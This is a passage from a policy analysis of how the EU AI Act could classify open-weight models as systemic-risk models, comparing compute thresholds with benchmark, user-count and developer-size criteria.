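Developers also need to know early whether a model will count as a systemic-risk model. They can plan the compute for a training run, but they can't be sure of a model's benchmark scores until they have trained it. Benchmarks would therefore work better alongside the compute threshold than as a replacement for it. Developers could use planned compute to tell early whether a model is likely to be covered, and test results could be used to identify efficient models below the threshold before or soon after release.

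Regnier described roughly this combination in 2025. The February 2026 note may instead imply that the compute figure would be reviewed first and the criteria for systemic risk later. That order would be wrong for open-weight models, because raising the figure without adding benchmarks would remove Llama 3.1 405B, K3 and V4-Pro from the list without adding any others.

#### Numbers of users

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a threshold based on reach, with extra duties for online platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The argument for a similar threshold for AI models is that a fault in a widely used model can spread through many products at once. The Joint Research Centre has published a study of reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

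A test based on user numbers would have the same problem as the user criteria in Annex XIII, because the users of open-weight models are hard to count. A developer that only uploads files would have a large advantage over one that runs a popular app. Some of the worst dangers also don't depend on popularity. One criminal group could attack many hospitals with a capable model that has only a thousand users.

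A developer also can't know how many users a model will have before release, which is when testing is most useful for open weights. User numbers are better suited to their current role as one of several criteria for designating a model.

#### The developer instead of the model

A company-level test would apply the duties to developers above a certain size, measured by revenue or research spending. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists developer-focused governance among the possible responses to distillation and reinforcement learning. It also mentions qualitative criteria but describes the Commission as short of resources, and judging each model on its qualities would take many more staff than checking a number.

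This approach would remove several of the hardest questions in classifying open-weight models. The AI Office would not need to decide whether Kimi K2.5 is a new model or a version of K2. It would matter much less how DeepSeek's specialists count towards V4-Pro, or whether Behemoth's predictions count towards Maverick, because the developer would have the same duties either way. Small companies and universities would be exempt without calculating anything.

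California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A company test alone would cover some small models and miss some very capable ones. Meta would have systemic-risk duties for Muse Glimmer, a model that runs on a personal computer, unless the law also set a minimum for the model. A small developer with little revenue could release a model as capable as K3 and have no such duties. Revenue is an especially poor guide for open weights because a company can give away a very capable model and earn almost nothing from it. Research spending would be a better measure, but the AI Office would have to verify it for private companies in China, which may be harder than checking a compute figure against a model's published size.
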